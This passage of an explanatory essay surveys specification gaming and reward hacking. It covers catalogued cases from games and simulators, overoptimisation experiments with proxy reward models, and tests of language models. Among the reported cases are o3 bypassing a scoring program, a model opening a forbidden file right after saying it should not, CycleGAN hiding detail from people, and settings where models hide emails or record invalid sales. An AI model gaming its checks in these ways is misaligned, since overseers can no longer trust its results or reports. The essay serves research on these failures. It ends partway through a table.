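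The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the computer game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side. To guide training, the designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the hit points and shield points that enemy units lost. Damage is a good proxy for winning against most enemies, because the total available equals the enemies' total health and a team can earn the full reward for it only by destroying them all.

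But units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields. Suppose such a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. A team earns 150 points if it destroys the unit at once, but it can earn 50 points again and again by stripping the shield and letting it recover, for as long as the battle lasts. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained agents did this, letting Protoss units recover when they could have eliminated them. The boat's targets likewise reappeared after each hit. A score that counts events can be inflated in this way whenever the events can repeat without bringing the goal any closer.

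### An unguarded environment

The scoring rule may be sound while the environment in which the system acts is flawed. Many of these cases involve bugs in simulators. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, made of jointed blocks, to swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps using the Euler method, which calculates each new position as if speed and force stayed constant during the step. This works well for slow movements, but errors build up when a body part moves fast. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that swam at high speed by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, using energy created by these errors.

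The arithmetic for a weight bouncing on a spring shows why twitching made Sims's creatures faster. The simplest version of the Euler method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, where *ω* is how fast the weight oscillates (in radians per second) and *h* is the length of the step in seconds. In real physics, the energy would stay the same. A hundred steps add only about 1 percent to the energy if *ωh* is 0.01, but ten steps multiply it by about nine if *ωh* is 0.5. Nothing in the creatures represented this formula, but those that happened to twitch went faster, so the algorithm kept and varied them.

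In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored the braking force as a number with a maximum size, and larger numbers rolled over to zero. Software that applied an enormous force therefore seemed to put no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and it received a perfect score. The score was most wrong for the worst landings. The theorem that optimisation brings steady gains assumes that error is independent of true value, but here error depended strongly on true value.

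Dharna and colleagues admit that the line between a flawed score and an unguarded environment is fuzzy. Their classification depends to some extent on how researchers fixed the problem. In another StarCraft case, agents scored well by running out of the area in which they controlled their soldiers. Dharna and colleagues class this as a problem with the environment because the researchers changed how the boundary worked. They would have classed the same behaviour as a problem with the score if the researchers had instead subtracted points for leaving.

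### A fallible judge

A designer who cannot write down a good score can ask a person to judge the results. Researchers in a 2017 project used this method to train a simulated claw to grasp an object. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to success, and a program inferred the reward from those choices. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, and a claw hovering between the camera and the object looked much like a claw holding it. The person approved clips of the hovering claw, so training reinforced the hovering.

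The judge had the right goal in mind but could not see depth. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made distance easier to estimate. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify one. This is the argument for using human judges, but it applies only to what they can perceive.

Automated tests can also pass faulty programs. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs computer programs by evolving changes to them. In one experiment, GenProg had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, which left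 the test with nothing to compare against, and every candidate then received a perfect score.

### Learners that help each other

In some designs, one learning system's reward depends on how another behaves instead of on a fixed judge. In PAIRED, a training method from 2020, one system generates game levels and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gets nothing for a level so hard that both score 0 or so easy that both score 10. If the antagonist scores 10 and the protagonist 7, the generator's reward is 3, and the level is one that can be solved but that the protagonist has not yet mastered. The protagonist should therefore always face challenges it can learn from.

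The researchers then tried the method in a robotics simulator, where the generator altered the resistance in a robot's joints while the robot was moving. Training failed. The generator appeared to distinguish between the two players, and it made the task much harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, but neither player learned anything useful. The original design compared both players on the same level, whereas the new version let the generator respond to whichever player it faced, so the two no longer had the same task.

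Nobody established how the generator told the players apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the players may have come to differ in their positions and movements, and that the antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that let the generator identify it. They call the outcome collusion, but the generator could have produced it without the antagonist's cooperation.

CycleGAN, which learns to turn one kind of image into another, is a clearer case of two systems working together. Researchers trained it to convert aerial photographs into maps and then convert the maps back into photographs that matched the originals. A plain map lacks the detail needed for an exact match, so the network that drew the maps learned to add a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second network used it to reconstruct the photograph. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final image,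 although the map showed only flat grey there. The objective rewarded the pair for reproducing the original photograph, and hiding the detail in the map was easier than learning what a building looks like.

### What a collection of cases can prove

A single well-documented case proves that specification gaming can happen. These collections also show that it can't be peculiar to one algorithm or one careless laboratory. Their cases date from the early 1990s to the 2020s and involve evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, networks trained on images, and language models. Some exploits recur under different methods. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. According to Dharna and colleagues, reinforcement learning later produced closely related exploits in a different simulator.

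However, the collections do not show how often specification gaming occurs, because researchers have nothing to report when a scoring rule works as intended. Ninety submissions could have come from 200 projects or from 20,000, and the resulting paper would look the same. The successes in the two papers do not help to estimate the rate, because researchers submitted only those they found surprising.

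Published research does not supply the missing figures either, because it under-reports failures, whereas the catalogues contain little else. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and that reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. They believe that a mismatch between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common way in which evolution surprises researchers. This is a judgement about the share of surprises, not the share of projects, and they propose a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised at all.

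The stories are also unrepresentative in kind. The 2026 call particularly asked for behaviour that might seem unsafe, but most of the cases in the paper took place in games, simulators and laboratories, where the worst result was a wasted experiment. Researchers mostly work in such settings and can talk about them freely. Memorable failures are also more likely to be collected. People remember a burning boat going round in circles, but a proxy that leaves a system 5 percent worse than it could have been makes a dull story and probably goes unnoticed. The collections are therefore a poor guide to how serious specification gaming usually is, and they may miss its most ordinary form.

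### Whether these are just bugs

A sceptic can accept every one of these stories and still find them unimportant. On this view, the catalogues list mistakes that designers made and fixed in the course of normal engineering, such as bad scoring rules and faulty simulators. The sceptic can add that a simulator bug has no bearing on the real world, because the laws of physics have no bugs.

Many cases in the catalogues support this. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the best networks ignored nearly everything they saw. Food and poison always alternated, so an animal could eat every second object without looking. The problem disappeared when the researchers randomised the order. In another experiment, an agent exploring the game Pokémon Red received a reward for every new screen. It stopped in the first town to watch animated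 flowers and water, because their movement kept producing screens that counted as new. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug results from a deeper problem. Designers have to leave things out of any specification, so they rely on assumptions they may never have considered. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that manages road traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable system could find one. Dharna and colleagues add that experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and they recommend distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Calling the result a designer's error explains little if even experts cannot write a sound objective at the first attempt.

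Repairs provide a test of the two views. If the sceptic is right, one repair should usually be enough. If the trouble lies in assumptions nobody has noticed, a repair should often expose another. The catalogues contain both outcomes:

| Task | First exploit | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures had to jump high | Tall bodies that stood still | Measure the height of the block that started lowest | Pole-shaped creatures toppled over and swung their foot into the air |
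| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at a single point | Forbid atoms from sharing a point | Arrangements that broke another law of physics |
| Two teams played hide-and-seek | Hiders carried a wall away and ran for ever | Enclose the area and penalise leaving it | Seekers rode on top of boxes; hiders pushed ramps out through the walls |
| Tell food from poison | Eating every second object | Randomise the order | No further exploit reported |
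| Explore Pokémon Red | Watching flowers and water | Raise the threshold for novelty | The agent explored the map |

Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and evolution had favoured organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards.

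His second repair worked. While the experiment was running, he tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Both earlier versions had measured a proxy, the organism's behaviour in a separate test, but this one measured copying speed in the experiment itself. The case supports the sceptic because the problem had a solution, but it also shows that a repair can leave the weakness in place if it keeps the same kind of proxy.

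These histories cannot show how often a first repair fails, because they are subject to the same selection. A chain of exploits makes a better story than a single one, and a project that ends after its first repair may end before anyone finds a second exploit. The carbon project stopped when the physicists lost patience, so nobody knows how many more rounds of repair it would have needed.

The StarCraft agents are a closer test. Dharna and colleagues say that the researchers patched the shield problem and the agents then broke the simulator, which would confirm the reply to the sceptic. Jakob Foerster, who supplied the second story, gives an account that does not support this order. He places the story in "the first experiments", which used no shaping reward, while the shield exploit depended on one, the points for damage. The two exploits therefore seem to come from different versions of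 the task. "Broke" is also too strong, since the simulator worked as its makers had built it.

Foerster describes how the rewards kept rising and the researchers believed that their agents were learning to win battles. When they watched the agents play, they found that the soldiers ran out of the area in which the agents controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was quite competent, then took control and fought the battles for them. These experiments gave no points for damage, so removing such points could not have prevented this. The researchers had assumed, without stating it, that any battle won would be won by the agents in training.

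The case gives both sides some support. As the sceptic would expect of engineering, the researchers found the two exploits by looking, Samvelyan's team closed the second by changing what happened at the boundary, and the task became a popular benchmark. But the exploits came from unrelated assumptions, so fixing one would have taught a designer nothing about the other. The reward was no help in detecting them either, since it was rising for the wrong reason.

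An experiment with real hardware weakens the sceptic's argument about physics. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a near-perfect score but produced no stable signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying waves from nearby computers that happened to be steady enough during the two-millisecond test. The researchers had assumed that the signal would come from inside the circuit, and the search exploited that assumption without any simulator or software bug. It had no representation of the room or its computers, but it could still exploit them because anything that affects the score can affect which candidates survive.

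Long use also does not guarantee that an environment is free of exploitable bugs. An evolutionary algorithm playing the old arcade game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that left the first level flashing while its score kept rising. With it, the best published score went from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers did not know of the bug even after decades of play, though they had worked on a different version.

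In a related case in the game NetHack, a newer agent found a loophole that none of the earlier algorithms tested on the task had found. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and earlier methods had often failed. The new agent, trained partly on a language model's judgements of what progress looks like, succeeded 40 percent of the time, but it turned out never to have left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, which counted as success. The agent's developers suspect that it explored more deeply and so encountered rarer parts of the game, but they did not test that explanation directly.

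Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a failure does. In a simulator, a researcher can run the system, watch it, fix the flaw and start again, and a failed attempt wastes only time. The sceptic is right that this process usually makes progress under those conditions. But it depends on someone noticing the exploit before it does harm, and in several of these cases the researchers noticed it only because somebody doubted a good score or happened to watch a recording.

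### Deployed systems and finance

Neither the 2026 collection of 26 cases nor the 2018 collection includes a case from finance or a failure in a commercial system that customers relied on. Krakovna's list includes a few cases from everyday use. In one, a man trained his robot vacuum cleaner to go fast without touching its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Another concerns Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

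The absence of trading cases from these catalogues is weak evidence that such failures are rare. The calls for stories went to research mailing lists, academic networks and social media, so they were much more likely to reach someone who trains game-playing agents than someone who runs a trading desk. A firm that finds its algorithm exploiting a flaw also has reasons to keep quiet, including its reputation, its competitors and possible legal claims. Researchers can replay a simulated boat race to show what went wrong, but after a bad day in a market, people may not agree on what the algorithm's owner wanted.

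We also can't assume that there are many hidden cases, because firms test systems before they use them and may catch many of these failures at the same stage as the researchers did. Nearly every failure in the catalogues involves a search, so for an execution algorithm with fixed rules, the cases are relevant mainly to the process that chose its settings.

The nearest thing to an industrial case involves a fusion reactor in Lausanne. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the magnetic coils that hold the reactor's hot plasma in place. An early version kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists who ran the reactor. But it did so partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues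 that the physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared something would break. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

Everybody wanted a stable plasma, so the controller had not gamed its objective. The strain was a side effect, and the controller had no information about it. The physicists recognised the danger because they knew the machine, and they had good reason to speak up because it was theirs. An execution algorithm can put a similar strain on a market without anyone having both the knowledge and the motive to raise the alarm. The traders who bear the cost usually cannot tell whose order moved the price, and the client who gave the order may see only that it was filled.

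## Experiments that increase optimisation pressure

Experiments can show whether stronger optimisation does more damage. The stories in the catalogues cannot, because each concerns a single system that optimised roughly as hard as its makers happened to allow. In the experiments, researchers fix a proxy, train a series of systems to optimise it increasingly hard, and score each system on both the proxy and a separate measure of the intended goal that is not used in training. Researchers call this second measure the true or "gold" reward. If only the optimisation pressure varies, they can attribute any fall in the true reward to that pressure, and the scores across the series show how the reward falls as the pressure increases.

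### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the founding study. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks:

- In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It sees only the positions and speeds of its own cars and of the cars directly in front and behind.
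- In the pandemic task, it tightens, relaxes or keeps the current social distancing rules each day. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, working from noisy readings of the past four hours.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

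The faults were the kind a sensible designer might introduce. For example, a city that wants short commutes and gentle acceleration could give acceleration too little weight, measure speed instead of commuting time, or measure speed on only part of the road.

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. The proxy reward generally rose with size. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases:

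| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
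| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

A bigger network is not always more capable, so the experiments also varied ability in other ways. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, apparently with the same smooth-movement proxy that the table lists as harmless. The count of five therefore depends partly on the kind of pressure. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infections had a similar, smaller effect in the pandemic task, so an operator who watched only the proxy would have seen almost no change in either task.

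### Cars stopped on the ramp

In one traffic task, self-driving cars join a highway from a ramp. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all the vehicles. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for them. But the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

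Some invented figures show how a car that stops on the ramp can raise the average speed and also lengthen the average journey. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres a second and arrive in 111 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres a second. The average speed, counting the stationary car as zero, is then 28.6 metres a second, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. But if the car waits ten minutes before it can go, the average journey takes 129 seconds.

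The proxy, average speed, did not account for how long each person had been waiting. A stationary car lowers the average by the same amount however long it stands there, but its passengers' delay grows every minute. The agent received no data on journey times, so it was a narrow optimiser.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that this proxy tracks commuting time in ordinary driving, but Pan and colleagues measured a negative correlation in their own agents' driving. In most of their other tasks the correlation stayed positive, though it was usually weaker after training. The true reward still fell in some of these tasks, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

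### Abrupt changes

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, and extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions and found that the agents' behaviour usually changed qualitatively at the same point, as when cars stopped merging.

The evidence that the fall is sharp is weaker than the evidence that it happens. Pan and colleagues later sorted the trained agents from five of the tasks into acceptable and problematic, and had between 10 and 23 clear cases for each task. With so few points, a steep but gradual decline could look like a sudden drop. Merging is also close to an all-or-nothing choice, so a small improvement in ability could make an agent switch strategies.

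The paper also tested whether an operator could catch the change without seeing the true reward. The detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. A detector's score was how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, and guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic task but 45 percent on the pandemic task, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

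### Who decides what the true reward is

The glucose result depends on an unusual choice of goal. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more than it saved at the prices Pan and colleagues assumed. Those prices were $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units.

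*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulator but reverses the roles, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the true reward. Optimising the proxy saves money without reducing the risk to the patient. Both experiments show that the two measures diverge under optimisation pressure, but neither can show which one a patient would want. The pandemic experiment has the same weakness. The larger network imposed restrictions early, before intensive-care units filled up, and kept both infections and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may provoke unrest, but some governments would welcome the outcome.

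The researchers wrote the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. Some of the proxies still turned out to be harmless. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level.

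Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, sampled far more widely. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. That figure depends partly on how they drew the rewards, and a sample with more near-perfect proxies would presumably have produced fewer falls. But it shows that falls can be common even when nobody designs the proxy to fail.

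### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring the same effect in language models is expensive, because the intended goal is usually what people prefer and a precise curve needs a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

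The experiments applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, much as the firm in the earlier example picked the best of 1,000 settings. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model step by step. For both methods, the experiments used KL divergence to measure the distance from the original model. In best-of-*n* sampling this equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

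Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The original model's average score is zero. The coefficient *α* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* sets how fast exploitation of the proxy's errors reduces the gain. Both values differ between methods. The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

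For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls. The table takes *α* = 1 and two invented values of *β* to show what a more robust proxy is worth:

| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | Gold score if *β* = 0.2 | Gold score if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
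| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

With the weaker proxy, sampling a million answers gives a worse result than sampling 100, but with the stronger one the score is still rising at a million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 answers before running the experiment with 60,000, and the formula successfully predicted the result. Larger proxy models produced higher gold scores and lower values of *β*. In reinforcement learning, *α* was the same for every size of proxy, so a larger proxy helped only by slowing the damage. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance.

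Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same gain or the same damage. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

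A trading firm could run a similar experiment. It could pick the cheapest setting from sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 using one year's orders, then calculate what each pick would have cost on the next year's orders. This would measure the harm to its clients from searching too many settings, but not the harm to anyone else.

The main limit of the design is that the gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment does not measure any gap between the model's scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models were also built in the same way, so they may share errors, and the gold model could miss some of the exploitation.

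### What later work has confirmed and revised

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, to find how far a developer can optimise the proxy with a given amount of data. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises √(log *M*) by only about 40 percent. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a looser limit risks over-optimisation and a tighter one wastes data.

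The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. In the main test, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but log *M* without the square root explained 99.0 percent. The experiments also only selected among answers from a fixed model, or reweighted them, and the paper leaves tests with human raters and full training to future work.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found Gao's curves in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, the best-of-*n* form, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in the gold score is better established than either equation.

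True quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation pressure increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the best answer still scores highest. Depending on which answers the proxy overrates, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

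Developers now often have a language model judge answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company marked the same test answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. That score then fell, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

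Constant generosity in the weaker judge could not have produced this pattern, because it would not make the stronger judge's score fall. But the stronger judge's own errors could have grown as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues examined the answers and the criteria that the weaker judge wrongly marked as met. They found evidence of template-like shortcuts in both.

These experiments give conflicting results on whether more capable systems exploit a proxy more. In Pan's simulators, larger networks often did. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that two sizes are a small sample, and cites a case in which a model of 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one of 1 billion.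 In Yang's late training runs, the proxy judge overrated the 8-billion-parameter models by 37 to 40 points and the smallest, at 1.7 billion, by 48 to 50.

One possible explanation is that Pan's smallest networks could not carry out the exploit, whereas even a small language model can write a tidy template. Size is also a poor way to compare ability across generations of models. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CHEATBENCH* that earlier models cheated less than current ones on matched tasks, but those models differ in training as well as ability.

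### Stopping early

The proxy keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so it doesn't show when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule by treating policies as points on a map where each reward rises in one direction. Suppose the true reward rises to the north and the proxy to the north-east. A search that follows the proxy raises both rewards until it reaches the edge of the map, beyond which no policy exists. If the edge runs 17 degrees south of east, the search can still raise the proxy by moving along it, but the true reward falls.

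The designer can detect the turn because the proxy then rises more slowly. Each step along the edge adds only 47 percent as much as a step in open ground. If the designer knows that the proxy is at most *θ* degrees off, the search should stop when this percentage falls below sin *θ*. For 45 degrees the threshold is 71 percent, so the rule stops this search at the edge.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It loses reward because it guards against a fall under every goal within the angle. The true reward might have risen to the east, and then following the edge would have been right. The designer also needs a trustworthy limit on the angle, perhaps from occasional expert judgements. If the limit is too small, the protection can fail completely. Karwowski and colleagues recommend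 the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. The penalty raised the language model's proxy score at a given divergence but did not change its gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a penalty on the situations a system reaches. It improved the true reward in Pan's traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and in a test with a language model. The usual penalty on actions was hard to tune in some tasks, because a setting strong enough to prevent reward hacking could leave little room for improvement. The difference may be because, as in the traffic task, braking is an ordinary action, but a car parked indefinitely on a ramp is a situation that human drivers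 almost never create. Penalising situations requires an extra network to estimate how far the system has moved from the reference policy.

### Ensembles and retraining

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares ways of combining the scores. Suppose three models give one answer 2, 2 and 8 points, and all three give another answer 3 points. The average favours the first answer, though the 8 may be an error. Taking the lowest score favours the second, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement can do the same. None of these methods helps if all three models make the same mistake.

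*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) began by reproducing the rise and fall in gold scores with a single reward model. Using three separate reward models reduced the damage, and one model with three scoring heads on a shared body reached similar gold scores while using less memory and computing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also tries to avoid the extra memory and computing needed to train and run several full models.

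Developers can also collect fresh judgements during training and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that this slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains, but they did not test it, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits them with showing it. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, *k* rounds of retraining add *βd* ln *k* to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen.

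### Changing the rubric during training

When a system is trained on a fixed list of criteria, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every step. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each step. This needed no extra calls to the judge and barely affected the training reward. Late in training on science questions, leaving out half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. On medical questions, its score rose from 28.2 to 30.1 percent, and the smallest model did not improve. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

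Yang's method slows the decline but does not prevent it. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5 percent, so a developer who stopped it there would have done better than one who used the new method and trained to the end. Finding that peak required the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the cheap one. Yang and colleagues could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training step.

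## Tests of models with broad knowledge

A common explanation for specification gaming is that the system did not understand what people wanted. This fits CoastRunners well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to work. It could not have known that it was exploiting the score. Any narrow optimiser similarly lacks knowledge of anything outside its domain.

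Language models can usually state the intended goal of a task, so they can be used to test whether ignorance of that goal explains specification gaming. If ignorance were the whole cause, a model that can state the goal should not game the specification, a reminder of the goal should stop the behaviour, and more capable models should game specifications less often.

### Asking the model

METR asked OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program skipped the calculation and looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out. It also kept the software from measuring the true running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits did match the user's intention,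 so ignorance of what the user wanted could still explain those.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made the scoring easier to bypass, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Human testers earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

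A model's later answer is weak evidence of what guided its action. Shkolnikov (2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He told two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have held different secret choices. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. When the prompt had fixed the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

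By the same reasoning, o3 may have classed its plan as improper only when METR asked. Its answers show that it could recognise the misconduct, but not that this knowledge played any part when it wrote the program.

A statement made before the act is better evidence, and Phan and colleagues recorded one in CHEATBENCH. Each task calls for honest work but offers an opportunity to cheat, usually through a planted clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a target, so that a manager could assess its skill. A log revealed where a colleague's accepted designs were stored. After seven of its own designs had failed, the model wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at the file, then opened the file with its next command. This shows that a model can state the right rule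 and immediately break it, but a single excerpt cannot show how often this happens.

### Gaming outside programming

METR suggests that models may treat some technical tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That excuse is less plausible in ordinary office work. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of them outside coding:

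| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival to a different product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, announced score | Picking a wrong answer that the grader will reward |
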